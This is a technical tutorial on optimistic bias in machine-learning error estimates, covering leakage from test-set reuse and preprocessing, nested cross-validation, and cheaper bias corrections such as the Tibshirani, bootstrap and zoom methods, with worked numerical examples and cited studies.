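The colon cancer data used by Boulesteix and Strobl has only 62 samples. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, split it into 31 samples for training and 31 for testing, and repeated this 50 times. The lowest average test error, 17.5%, came from a classifier that used 26 genes. Estimating an error of that size from a single test set of 31 samples would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points and leave only half the data for training.

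They concluded that setting samples aside is impractical when there are so few, and recommended repeating the selection inside every fold of cross-validation, as nested cross-validation does.

### Choosing the checkpoint or the seed on test scores

Training a neural network produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from different points in training. An analyst who computes the test error of every checkpoint and reports the lowest is using the test set as a validation set.

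Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, examined the shared code of a benchmark for detecting unusual graphs, such as molecules with an abnormal structure. The code kept the checkpoint with the highest ROC AUC on the test set. This raised the average score of the benchmark's 12 detectors by 5.12 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with using the last checkpoint. Eight of the 14 other code bases they examined also used test labels to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters.

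Some of this gain was real, because the last checkpoint is not always the best. To separate the real part from the bias, Lu and Yan chose the checkpoint on one half of the test graphs and scored it on the other half. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 2.86 points. Choosing on the same half used for scoring added another 3.64 points, so slightly more than half of the total gain in this experiment was optimistic bias. Even the real part may be unachievable in practice, since the detectors are meant for settings without labelled anomalies.

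Moon and colleagues found that four of their nine attack detectors used test labels to choose a checkpoint, a threshold or a whole model. They trained 160 models, 40 for each of four configurations, and compared the checkpoint chosen using test labels with the last checkpoint. The average score was 0.16 to 0.33 lower with the last checkpoint, on a scale of 0 to 1, but the ranking of the configurations did not change. The size of that drop would matter to an operator deciding whether to install such a system.

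The effect can be large even for one training run if the set of examples is small. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language-model agents, the best checkpoint scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two accuracy measures with about 36 questions, but 55.6% and 35.0% with 500.

Choosing a random seed by its test result is the same mistake. Roth trained random forests on almost 2,000 data sets and reported the best test result from several seeds. Compared with the average seed, this added 0.012 to the ROC AUC with five seeds and 0.026 with 100. Logistic regression gained nothing, because it gives the same model with every seed. The random forests' gain from ten seeds was 0.016 in this experiment but 0.045 in another of Roth's, so its size is uncertain. Analysts who choose among seeds should use the validation set, as they would for any other hyperparameter.

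### Preparing the data before splitting it

With 2,000 genes and 62 samples, some genes will match the diagnosis across all the samples by chance. An analyst who picks those genes using all 62 samples and then cross-validates a classifier scores it on samples that helped choose its features.

Ambroise and McLachlan showed how misleading this can be by scrambling the diagnoses 20 times, so that there was nothing to learn. When they chose genes using all the samples, a classifier with 128 genes had a cross-validation error close to zero. When they chose them separately within each fold, the error was 40% to 45%, as expected from guessing. With the real diagnoses, another classifier had an error of 6.5% with three genes before this correction, and about 15% with more than seven genes after it.

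*Common pitfalls*, a guide from the machine learning library scikit-learn, gives an example with a held-out test set. The data has 200 examples, 10,000 random features and labels assigned by coin flip. Selecting the best 25 features on all the data before splitting gives a test accuracy of 76%, while selecting them on the training data alone gives 50%.

This mistake matters most when there are many features and few examples. Roth found that it raised ROC AUC by an average of 0.018 on data sets with more than one feature for every ten examples, but made little difference at more typical sizes.

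Rescaling each feature with a mean and standard deviation computed on all the data is much less dangerous, although textbooks warn against it. Roth tested this on 2,047 data sets and found an average effect of 0.000 on ROC AUC. The scaling uses no labels, and any one test example barely moves the mean. Fitting the scaler on the training data alone is still the better habit, because it takes no extra work and the same code will handle steps that do use labels. One such step replaces each category, such as a brand name, with the average label of its examples. Doing this on all the data raised ROC AUC by 0.021.

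Near-duplicates are another problem, for example when a shop displays the same review under two colours of a kettle. If one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can get the test copy right by memorising the training copy. Roth copied test rows into the training data and found that the algorithms best able to memorise single examples benefited most. Duplicating 5% of the rows inflated ROC AUC by 0.011 more for decision trees than for logistic regression, and duplicating 30% inflated it by 0.064 more. The analyst should remove duplicates before splitting the data, or keep all copies on the same side of the split.

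Scrambling the labels, as Boulesteix and Strobl did to measure selection bias, can also reveal many of these errors. The analyst scrambles the labels and reruns everything, including the feature selection. If the test error is clearly better than guessing, test labels have influenced the model or the choice of result. The check does not detect near-duplicates, because scrambling gives the two copies unrelated labels.

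### Going back after a disappointing result

Suppose again that every configuration has a true error of 20%. The best of 100 configurations on the validation set has an error of 16.8% there and 20.5% on the 1,000 test reviews. This gap is expected, because the validation error is too low and the test error is close to the true error. But the analyst was hoping for 17%, so they train 20 new variants, score each one on the test set and keep the best.

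If the errors are independent, the lowest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean. The analyst will therefore report an error of about 17.6% for a model that is no better than the old one. The usual 95% interval around that figure will miss the true error nearly half the time. If the variants make similar mistakes, with a correlation of 0.9, the bias is about 0.7 points instead of 2.4.

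Returning to tuning after a poor test result also causes some bias, even if the analyst tunes only on the validation data. Suppose a project needs an error of 20% or less, and both the original model and its replacement have a true error of 20%. If the original meets the target on the test set, the analyst reports its test error. If not, they tune again on the validation data, test the new model and report its error instead. In the half of cases where the original passes, its reported error averages 19.0%. In the other half, the replacement's error averages 20%. The average reported error is therefore 19.5%, which is too low because the analyst replaces only unlucky scores. If the two models make nearly the same mistakes, the bias almost vanishes because the replacement gets a similarly unlucky score.

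An analyst who wants to improve a model after seeing its test error can treat the old test set as extra validation data and collect a new test set. Dive into Deep Learning recommends this for a series of competitions, and suggests keeping several test sets in reserve. This is harder when many research groups share a public test set, because nobody can count all the choices its scores have influenced.

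### What a test error does not cover

A reserved test set may still differ from the data the model will be used on. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a face recognition system trained on schoolchildren and then used on the general population. If the test photographs also show schoolchildren, the test error can be far lower than the error on adults.

A test score also doesn't reveal shortcuts in the data. On one of Lu and Yan's data sets, a simple method that uses only each graph's size gets a ROC AUC of 98.7 out of 100, so a high score on that data does not show that a detector recognises abnormal structure. When they compared normal and abnormal graphs of similar size on six data sets, the average score of eight detectors fell from 61.1 to 53.8, where 50 is chance.

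The data can also change after the test. New products and new slang may raise a review classifier's error within months, even if the test set contained the most recent reviews available. To detect this, the analyst has to periodically label a sample of new reviews and score the frozen model on them.

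## Nested cross-validation

The colon cancer data has only 62 samples, too few to reserve a useful test set. Nested cross-validation uses every sample as test data once. The analyst divides the data into folds, leaves out one fold at a time, and repeats the entire hyperparameter search on the rest. They then test the chosen model on the fold left out, which was not used to train the model or choose its hyperparameters.

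### Tuning as part of training

Cross-validation estimates the error of a training algorithm, meaning any procedure that takes a data set and returns one model. Varma and Simon (2006) point out in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* that tuning fits this definition. An analyst who scores 100 configurations by cross-validation, picks the best and retrains with it on all the data has turned a data set into one model. They call this procedure a "wrapper algorithm", because it wraps cross-validation inside a search.

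Cross-validation gives a biased error estimate when part of the learning algorithm, such as tuning, stays outside it. This happens in flat cross-validation, which uses one round both to choose the configuration and to report its error. It also happens when genes are chosen on all the samples before a classifier is cross-validated. Repeating the selection inside every fold fixes both problems. Tsamardinos and colleagues write nested cross-validation in two lines of pseudocode, one that defines tuning as a learning algorithm and one that cross-validates it.

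### The algorithm

1. Divide the data into $K$ outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining data into inner folds, cross-validate every configuration on them, and choose the one with the lowest error.
3. Train a model with that configuration on all the data except the outer fold.
4. Score this model on the outer fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each outer fold, and average the losses over all the examples. This is the error to report.
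6. Run the same tuning procedure on all the data, and train the final model with the configuration it chooses.

Suppose an analyst splits 300 reviews into three outer folds of 100 (A, B and C) and compares three configurations, with weak, medium and strong regularisation. With fold A set aside, the analyst trains each configuration on B and scores it on C, then swaps the two folds. The next table shows the results for all three outer folds.

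| Outer fold | Inner error: weak | Inner error: medium | Inner error: strong | Chosen | Error on outer fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28.0% | 24.0% | 25.5% | Medium | 24% |
| B | 27.5% | 25.5% | 24.5% | Strong | 23% |
| C | 28.0% | 25.0% | 26.5% | Medium | 22% |

The nested estimate is the average of the last column, 23%. The analyst then carries out step 6, using the same three folds to tune on all 300 reviews:

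| Configuration | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 26% | 25% | 24% | 25% |
| Medium | 24% | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| Strong | 25% | 23% | 21% | 23% |

Medium regularisation performs best, so the analyst uses it to train a model on all 300 reviews, deploys that model and reports an error of 23%. With flat cross-validation, the analyst would deploy the same model but report 22%.

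The three outer errors also appear in the second table, because they come from the same models. Flat cross-validation picks one row using every column, whereas nested cross-validation picks a row for each column using only the other columns. Medium regularisation did unusually well on fold B, which helped it win the flat comparison. The nested estimate doesn't benefit from that result, because strong regularisation did best across folds A and C. The nested estimate will be lower than the flat one on some data sets, but on average it is at least as high.

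Data preparation also belongs inside the loops. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise refitting steps such as rescaling and feature selection for every inner model, and again on the full outer training data once the configuration is chosen.

The inner folds must also keep any groups in the data together. For example, an analyst might keep each person's reviews together in the outer folds but scatter them across the inner ones. The outer error would still be a sound estimate, but the inner loop could select configurations that are good at recognising individual writers, which would make the selected model worse.

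### Which error it estimates

Each outer fold acts as a test set for the model that the analyst tuned and trained without it. The average error over the folds is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average error of the models that the procedure produces from training sets as large as the outer ones (200 reviews in the example). The outer training sets overlap, but this affects only the spread of the estimate.

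Nested cross-validation estimates the error of the tuning procedure, not of the final model, as Baumann and Baumann (2014) stress in *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*. Krstajic and colleagues give an example in which one search tries three values of a hyperparameter and another tries 17. Both may choose the same final model, but their nested estimates will generally differ because the searches could have made different choices on other data.

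The deployed model's configuration comes from tuning on all the data, as it would without nesting, and none of the outer models is deployed. Nested cross-validation therefore changes the reported error but not the model. An analyst who needs a good model but no estimate of its error can skip the outer loop.

It is normal for the selected configuration to differ between outer folds. Krstajic and colleagues ran ordinary ten-fold cross-validation 50 times on toxicity data for 322 chemical compounds, with a new random split each time. The best number of components, their regression method's only hyperparameter, was 13 in 23 of the runs and ranged from 10 to 15 in the others. Such variation matters little if neighbouring values perform almost equally well. If the selected configurations are very different from each other, the dataset may be too small for such a wide search. Baygin and colleagues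 suggest reporting how often each configuration was selected.

### Why the outer folds must not choose the configuration

In the example, the model from fold C had the lowest outer error, but that is little reason to deploy it. Each outer error comes from only 100 reviews and has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so a difference of one or two points between folds is almost no evidence that one model is better. If the three models were equally good, the lowest of their errors would be about 3.6 points too low on average. Choosing a model by its outer error turns the outer folds into validation sets, which brings back the original bias.

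The same problem arises when an analyst runs nested cross-validation separately for several algorithms and reports the error of the winner. Each estimate is sound on its own, but selecting the lowest biases the reported error downwards. Suppose ten algorithms all have a true error of 20%, and their nested errors on 300 reviews have a correlation of 0.6. The lowest will be about 2.2 points too low on average. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the algorithm in the inner loop, as another hyperparameter.

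Like a reserved test set, the outer folds do not prevent overtuning. They only measure the error of the model that results.

### The cost

Let $C$ be the number of configurations. Tsamardinos and colleagues count the models for a version in which the inner loop reuses the $K-1$ folds that remain after setting one aside:

- Each outer fold needs $(K-1)C$ models for tuning and one for scoring, which makes $K\big((K-1)C + 1\big)$ in total.
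- The final model needs $KC$ models for tuning on all the data and one last training run, or $KC + 1$.

Together, the estimate and the final model require training $K^2C + K + 1$ models. With ten folds and 100 configurations, the estimate takes 9,010 models and the final model takes 1,001, for a total of 10,011. If each model takes five seconds to train, nesting increases the training time from 83 minutes to almost 14 hours. The outer folds do not depend on one another, so an analyst with ten machines can run them at the same time. Using five folds instead of ten reduces the total to 2,506 models.

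Some of these models are duplicates. If fold 1 is the outer test fold and fold 2 is the inner validation fold, the analyst trains on folds 3 to 10. Swapping the two folds gives the same training set, so each inner model appears twice. The outer models also reappear when the analyst tunes on all the data. If the search uses a fixed list of configurations, storing and reusing the models cuts the total from 10,011 to 5,501. An adaptive search may try different configurations in each outer fold, so reuse saves much less.

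When a neural network takes a day to train, training even a few hundred models may be impractical. Such networks usually have enough data for a reserved test set, which makes nesting unnecessary. For smaller data sets, several corrections require less computation than nesting because they reuse the predictions from a single round of cross-validation.

### Varma and Simon's experiment

Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation on simulated data that resembled data from gene activity studies. For each experiment they generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 6,000 features and 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes. In most experiments no feature was related to the class, so every classifier had a true error of 50%.

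They tuned two classifiers, shrunken centroids and a support vector machine (SVM), by flat cross-validation. Shrunken centroids pulls the average profiles of the two classes towards the overall mean, so that uninformative genes drop out, and then assigns a sample to the class with the closer average. Its one hyperparameter is the amount of shrinkage, which they chose by ten-fold cross-validation. The SVM has two hyperparameters, the penalty for training mistakes and the width of the kernel. They tuned it by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single sample, and selected its three features afresh in every fold.

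They measured the true error of each tuned classifier on 20,000 new samples. On data with nothing to learn, flat cross-validation gave these results:

| Classifier | Average tuned error | True error | Data sets with tuned error below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 18.5% |
| SVM | 41.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% for the last figure, which does not match its table of results. In about a fifth of these studies, a researcher would have reported an error below 30% for a classifier that did no better than guessing. The average bias was 12.2 percentage points for shrunken centroids, even though only one hyperparameter was tuned. With 40 samples, the standard error of an error rate near 50% is about 8 percentage points, so the search could easily pick a hyperparameter value whose estimated error was low by chance.

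They then put the whole tuning procedure inside an outer leave-one-out loop. For shrunken centroids on the same kind of data, the nested estimate averaged 54.2%, compared with a true error of 50.0%. They tested the SVM on data in which ten of the 6,000 features had means that differed between the classes by one standard deviation. Its nested estimate averaged 35.3%, and its true error was 32.0%.

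Nesting removed the optimistic bias, but both estimates were now three to four points too high.

### Why the nested estimate can be too high

Varma and Simon attribute the excess to training on 39 samples in the outer loop instead of 40. Smaller training sets usually make the estimate pessimistic. Bates and colleagues show this effect in an experiment with no tuning to confound it. They fitted logistic regression to simulated data with 100 observations and 20 features, and the model's true error averaged 28.7%. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 90 observations at a time, gave an estimate of 30.4%. Training on 80 and scoring on the other 20 gave 33.3%.

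The size of this effect depends on how much the model still improves with more data. With 9,000 reviews and ten outer folds, the difference in error between training on 8,100 reviews and on all 9,000 is likely to be smaller than the standard error. With a few dozen samples, the difference may be several percentage points. More outer folds reduce it because each model trains on more of the data.

However, a smaller training set cannot explain the 54.2%. Those data sets contained nothing to learn, so a classifier had a true error of 50% whether it was trained on 39 samples or 40. The probable cause is the leave-one-out design. Each data set had 20 samples of each class, so leaving out one sample always left 19 of its own class and 20 of the other. A classifier that always predicted the more common class in its training data would therefore get all 40 left-out samples wrong, and one that leaned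 even slightly towards that class would also tend to get them wrong.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured this effect on random data. Leave-one-out cross-validation gave regularised logistic regression an average ROC AUC of 0.23, when guessing gives 0.5. Random forests and nearest neighbours were much less affected, with an AUC of 0.48 each. Nested cross-validation with leave-one-out as the outer loop also gave estimates below chance, whether the inner loop used leave-one-out or five folds.

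The scores returned to 0.5 when the researchers also removed one random training example of the opposite class each time, which kept the class balance constant. Using folds with exactly the same class proportions also solves the problem. Austin and colleagues found that leave-one-out pushes tuning towards weaker regularisation, because heavily regularised models predict values closest to the class average and so their scores drop most. For these reasons, five or ten folds with similar class proportions are usually a safer choice for both loops.

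### Noise, and the case for repeating

An unbiased estimate from a single run can still be far off on a particular data set. Krstajic and colleagues studied 79 molecules, each labelled by whether it crosses from the blood into the brain. They ran ten-fold nested cross-validation 50 times, changing only the random division into folds. The estimated error ranged from about 13% to about 23%.

They therefore recommend repeating the whole nested procedure and reporting the average, lowest and highest results. Their own protocol needed 500 complete model selections for each data set, and each selection used 50 rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. That makes 250,000 training sets per data set, before counting the different hyperparameter values. They argue that cloud computing has made this affordable.

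Repeating removes the noise from the choice of folds, but every repeat uses the same 79 molecules. With an error near 17%, the standard error from having only 79 examples is about 4.2 points, and no number of repeats reduces it. The range of 13% to 23% that Krstajic and colleagues report reflects only the division into folds, and it would get wider with more repeats even as the average became steadier. They are therefore not quite right to interpret it as the range in which the model's true error could lie.

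A single small test set gives an even noisier estimate than nested cross-validation. On the colon cancer data, ten-fold nested cross-validation would score all 62 samples with models trained on about 56. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 13 for a single test set of 31. The true margin for nested cross-validation is somewhat wider, because the folds are not independent. Baumann and Baumann compared the two approaches for models that predict the activity of molecules, and they recommend nested cross-validation.

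Some people remain suspicious of cross-validation because every example serves for both training and testing at some point. One commentator on Stone's 1974 paper compared him to Uri Geller, the entertainer who appeared to bend metal objects. But this reuse does not itself introduce bias, because within each outer split the test fold is as separate from the training data as it would be in a single split.

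### Does nesting lead to a better choice of algorithm?

Flat cross-validation can mislead analysts who are choosing among algorithms as well as configurations, because an algorithm with more hyperparameters has more chances to score well by luck. Cawley and Talbot showed that biased protocols can change the ranking of classifiers. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018) later tested how often the bias changes which algorithm is chosen.

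They used 115 two-class data sets and 12 algorithms. Six times per data set, they chose an algorithm on a random half of the examples, once by flat and once by nested five-fold cross-validation, and measured the accuracy of both choices on the other half.

| Algorithms compared | Same choice by both methods | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SVM, gradient boosting | 71% | 33% |
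| All 12 | 62% | 8% |

When the two methods disagreed, the algorithms they chose were usually about equally good. To judge this, Wainer and Cawley compared the difference in accuracy with the unavoidable error in estimating accuracy on that data set. On average, the difference was 0.4 points smaller than the error. This standard is lenient on small data sets, where estimates are so noisy that a real loss of a point or two could be dismissed as irrelevant. On the 32 data sets with at least 2,000 examples, the two methods agreed more often, in 80% and 71% of cases.

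The result depends on each of the 12 algorithms having only one to three hyperparameters. Wainer and Cawley are less confident that it holds for algorithms with many more, such as deep networks or kernels with a separate width for every feature. Even among these 12, an extra hyperparameter seemed to matter. Gradient boosting, which had one more than the random forest or the SVM, ranked first on average by flat cross-validation and third by nested. Wainer and Cawley conclude that practitioners can use the flat method to pick an algorithm, but that researchers should not use it to show that one algorithm is better than another. The flat error of the chosen algorithm is also still too low to report as its generalisation error.

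A newer comparison found little difference between the two methods when there was only one hyperparameter to tune. *Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model* (Dubray-Vautrin, Gravrand and colleagues, 2025) simulated cancer patients with 15,000 gene measurements each and predicted relapse or death. The study measured ROC AUC at three years and chose the penalty strength by the cautious one-standard-error rule. The next table shows the average AUC for one type of penalty, the lasso, with the standard deviation over 100 simulated data sets in brackets.

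| Patients | Ordinary five-fold cross-validation | Nested | Independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.08) | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.56 (0.04) | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 (0.03) | 0.63 (0.03) | 0.60 |

The researchers recommend both methods and call ordinary cross-validation more stable, though the standard deviations here are almost the same. With 500 or more patients, the nested estimate was higher than the result on independent patients. Selection bias cannot explain this, because the outer folds were not used to choose the penalty. The nested procedure may have produced somewhat different models from those tested on the independent patients.

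### Another method with the same name

Bates and colleagues use "nested cross-validation" for a method with a different purpose. It widens the confidence interval around a cross-validation error, which is usually too narrow because the folds share training data. Its inner loop does not compare configurations. It works as follows:

1. Set aside one fold and run ordinary cross-validation on the others, which gives an estimate of the error.
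2. Train a model on those other folds and measure its error on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two errors.
4. Subtract the part of this squared difference that comes from having so few examples in the fold, which is the variance of their losses divided by their number.
5. Average the result over all the folds and many random divisions of the data.

The average estimates the mean squared difference between a cross-validation error and the true error, and its square root determines the width of the interval. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, the usual 90% intervals missed the true error far more than 10% of the time. The new intervals missed it 13% of the time and were about 1.5 times as wide.

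Computing the nested cross-validation interval for a single configuration takes 20,000 model fits with ten folds and the 200 random divisions that Bates and colleagues used. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (Cao and Stringer, 2026) obtains the same interval from one model fit, but only for certain methods such as ridge regression. In tests on small samples, *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) found that the intervals varied considerably and were often wider than necessary. *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024) argues that the intervals are not valid for flexible methods such as random forests, whose error falls too slowly as the data grows.

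The two methods can in principle be combined, since Bates and colleagues' method works with any training algorithm, including one that tunes its own hyperparameters. With 100 configurations and ten-fold tuning, this would require training about 20 million models. In a paper, "nested cross-validation" may refer to either method, but only the one that tunes in its inner loop corrects the bias from choosing a configuration.

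## Correcting the winning score without training more models

With ten folds and 100 configurations, nested cross-validation trains about 9,000 extra models to estimate a single error. Ordinary cross-validation already produces a held-out prediction for every example from every configuration, and an analyst who saves these predictions can estimate the optimistic bias from them in seconds. The estimate is approximate, since Shah and Li proved that no formula can remove the bias exactly in every case.

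### The Tibshirani correction

Tibshirani and Tibshirani treat each fold as a small search of its own. The configuration with the lowest average error wins overall, but in some folds another configuration does better, partly by luck. For each fold, they subtract the lowest error in that fold from the overall winner's error there, then average these differences to estimate the bias.

Write $e_k(\lambda)$ for the error of configuration $\lambda$ on fold $k$, $\hat\lambda$ for the overall winner and $\hat\lambda_k$ for the best configuration on fold $k$. With $K$ folds,

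$$\widehat{\mathrm{bias}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[e_k(\hat\lambda) - e_k(\hat\lambda_k)\big].$$

The analyst adds this to the winner's cross-validation error. The 300 reviews from the nested example give:

| Fold | Weak | Medium (winner) | Strong | Lowest in fold | Winner minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 24% | 25% | 24% | 0 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 23% | 20% | 0 |
| C | 24% | 22% | 21% | 21% | 1 point |
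| Average | 25% | 22% | 23% | | 0.33 points |

The corrected error is 22.3%, between the flat estimate of 22% and the nested estimate of 23%.

The formula treats the lowest error in a fold as an approximation of the lowest cross-validation error, and the winner's error in that fold as an approximation of its error on new data. Tibshirani and Tibshirani acknowledge that the winner's error in the fold is somewhat too low, because the analyst chose the winner partly on that fold's examples. This lowers the bias estimate. In *Correcting the optimally selected resampling-based error rate*, Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix (2011) show that the formula often overestimates the bias, because errors on a single fold vary much more than errors averaged over all folds, which makes the lowest error in a fold too extreme.

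The correction worked well on gene data from 128 tissue samples, 40 of them tumours. Tibshirani and Tibshirani tuned a classifier on half of the samples. The lowest cross-validation error was 4.7%, but the error on the other half was 8%. Their formula added 2.7 points, giving a corrected estimate of 7.4%. Over 100 random splits, the corrected estimate averaged 7.3% and the test error averaged 7.8%.

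The correction overshoots when many good configurations are compared on small folds. Suppose the analyst uses ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 reviews to compare the 100 independent configurations, each with a true error of 20%. The lowest overall error averages 16.8%, so the real bias is 3.2 points. The lowest error on a single fold of 100 reviews averages about 10.6%. The formula takes the difference between these two averages, 6.2 points, as the bias, which gives a corrected error of 23%.

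With leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single example. If every example has at least one configuration that gets it right, the lowest error in every fold is zero. The estimated bias then equals the winner's entire error, and the correction doubles that error. Tsamardinos and colleagues give the example of a classifier with an error of 70%, which the correction would raise to 140%.

Folds of four observations are also too small for the correction. In one of Tibshirani and Tibshirani's simulations, with 40 observations and uninformative features, the corrected error for nearest neighbours was 57.7% with ten folds of four and 52.4% with five folds of eight, when the true error was 50%. The correction can't be negative, so it makes the estimate worse when the lowest error is already above the true error. In their simulation with 400 observations, it raised the nearest-neighbour error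 from 29.1% to 30.5%, although the true error was 28.4%.

Bernau and colleagues instead proposed averaging the configurations' errors, weighting each by the estimated probability that its configuration would win on a new sample. With probabilities of 5%, 60% and 35% for the configurations in the table above, the estimate would be 22.5%. This average can never exceed the worst configuration's error, so it cannot reach a value like 140%. But estimating the probabilities requires modelling the errors as normally distributed, and Tsamardinos and colleagues cite a later study in which the method was optimistic with 40 or fewer examples and pessimistic with more.

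### Resampling the saved predictions

Bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation, which Tsamardinos and colleagues introduced, repeats the choice of configuration many times without retraining anything. The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing examples at random, with replacement, from the sample at hand. The method starts from a table with one row per example and one column per configuration, containing the held-out predictions:

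1. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all.
2. Choose the configuration with the lowest error on the drawn rows.
3. Compute that configuration's error on the rows left out.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several hundred times and average the errors from step 3.

The final model is the same as without the correction. Only the reported error changes.

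Here is a table small enough to follow by hand:

| Review | Configuration A | Configuration B | Configuration C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | right |
| 5 | right | wrong | right |
| 6 | right | right | right |

B wins with one mistake on the six reviews. Suppose the first resample draws reviews 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6. B makes no mistakes on these and wins again, but its error on the two reviews left out, 2 and 5, is 50%. Suppose the second draws 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 6. A makes no mistakes on these and wins, but it is wrong on both reviews left out, 1 and 4. Six reviews are far too few for a useful estimate, but the second resample shows how a configuration can win on reviews that happen to suit it and then do badly on others.

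Each row has probability $(1 - 1/N)^N$, or about 37%, of never being drawn, so roughly that share of the rows is left out each time. Those rows act as fresh data, because replacing one of them would not change which configuration wins. The separation is not quite as clean as in nested cross-validation, because the models that made the predictions on the drawn rows had trained on many of the rows left out.

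If we ignore that complication, the example with 100 equally good configurations gives these averages:

| Estimate | Average value |
|---|---|
| Lowest cross-validation error | 16.8% |
| Tibshirani correction, ten folds | 23.0% |
| Bootstrap correction | 20.0% |
| True error | 20.0% |

The bootstrap correction overestimates the error when the configurations differ in quality. Resampling adds about as much variance to each error as the original sampling did, so choosing on a resample is roughly as unreliable as choosing on half as many reviews. In the earlier example, with one configuration at 15% and 99 at 20%, the analyst picks the better one about 93% of the time, but it has the lowest error in only about 60% of the resamples. The bootstrap estimate therefore averages about 17%, while the chosen model's true error averages 15.4%. The uncorrected error is only about 0.4 points too low on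 average.

### How it compares with nested cross-validation

Tsamardinos and colleagues simulated 196 settings, with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 configurations, and ran each 500 times. Flat cross-validation overstated accuracy by up to 17 points, while nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction was more pessimistic than nested cross-validation by 1.3 points on average and by 3.4 points in the worst case, which had 20 examples. They advise against the Tibshirani correction, which was still too optimistic with 20 or 40 examples and too pessimistic with 60 or more.

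They also drew 1,060 small samples from nine real data sets and tuned 610 configurations on each, which took more than 135 million training runs. Both the nested and bootstrap estimates had little bias. With 40 examples, nested cross-validation overstated ROC AUC by about 0.03 on two of the data sets. The bootstrap estimates were mostly slightly pessimistic, but were optimistic on two data sets at some sample sizes.

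With ten folds and 610 configurations, the bootstrap correction needs 6,101 trained models, including the final one, and nested cross-validation needs 61,011. An analyst with enough compute for nested cross-validation can instead run ten rounds of ordinary cross-validation with different folds, then apply the bootstrap to all the predictions. On samples of 40 or more, this usually produced a better final model than nested cross-validation, because averaging over ten splits makes the choice of configuration less noisy. Each resample must then include all ten predictions for an example or none, since they tend to be right or wrong together.

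Pooling predictions from different folds can distort ROC AUC, which depends on how the model ranks the examples. If one fold's model gives systematically higher scores than another's, the pooled ranking can be misleading even if each model ranks its own fold well.

### An interval for the chosen model

The bootstrap also gives a 95% confidence interval. The analyst sorts the errors from 1,000 resamples and takes the 25th and 975th as its ends. Each error is computed on only about 37% of the rows, so the intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For a single configuration, the spread of the errors is about 1.3 times the usual standard error.

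Another kind of interval uses limits that hold for every candidate at once, and therefore for the chosen one, as in the fixed-list guarantee. Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, construct lower limits of this kind by resampling the predictions on a held-out set, without extra training.

*Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on 11 real data sets, with a search over 766 configurations. The next table shows how often a 95% lower limit for ROC AUC was below the chosen model's AUC. Each range covers the data sets on which the method could run.

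| Method | 50 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap correction | 93–97% | 92–100% |
| Bootstrap correction, resampling whole folds | 90–95% | 93–99% |
| Rink and Brannath | 19–94% | 91–100% |
| Bootstrap of the winner's predictions only | 28–44% | 59–90% |

Resampling whole folds is faster and nearly as accurate. Two of the four researchers also helped develop the original bootstrap correction, so an independent comparison would be useful. The last row matters most in practice. Resampling only the winner's predictions gives an interval that doesn't account for the selection, and with 50 examples that interval missed the true value more than half the time.

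*Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) found something similar for medical risk scores. With 150 patients, the 95% interval from a single-step bootstrap was reliable for one candidate score, but with 100 candidates it contained the true value only 70% of the time. The interval from a bootstrap that accounted for the selection contained it 91% of the time.

### The zoom correction

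The "zoom" correction of Zrnic and Fithian gives 95% intervals that are proven to contain the winning configuration's true error in at least 95% of repeated searches. The analyst must fix the list of configurations in advance and be able to bound how often a validation error differs from the true error by more than any given amount. The configurations' validation errors can depend on one another in any way.

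The simplest valid interval uses the union bound, which divides the 5% chance of a mistake equally among all the configurations. The zoom correction gives almost none of it to configurations that are far behind the winner. Suppose every validation error has a standard error of 1.26 points and approximately follows a normal distribution:

| Configurations | Margin above the winner's error |
|---|---|
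| 100 level with the winner | 4.4 points |
| 10 level with the winner, 90 far behind | 3.6 points |
| The winner, 99 far behind | 2.5 points |

The last margin is the usual one for a single configuration fixed in advance. Close competitors widen the interval because any of them could have scored highest by chance, and the interval must be valid whichever one did.

In the simple version of the method, a configuration is "far behind" and drops out only if its validation error is more than four margins above the winner's, or about 17.6 points here. Late in a tuning project, when all the remaining configurations are within a few points of one another, the zoom correction therefore gives the same upper margin as the union bound. An analyst who knows how the errors are correlated can get a shorter interval from the full version.

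The method also suits a single validation set better than cross-validation, where the dependence between folds makes the standard error hard to calculate.

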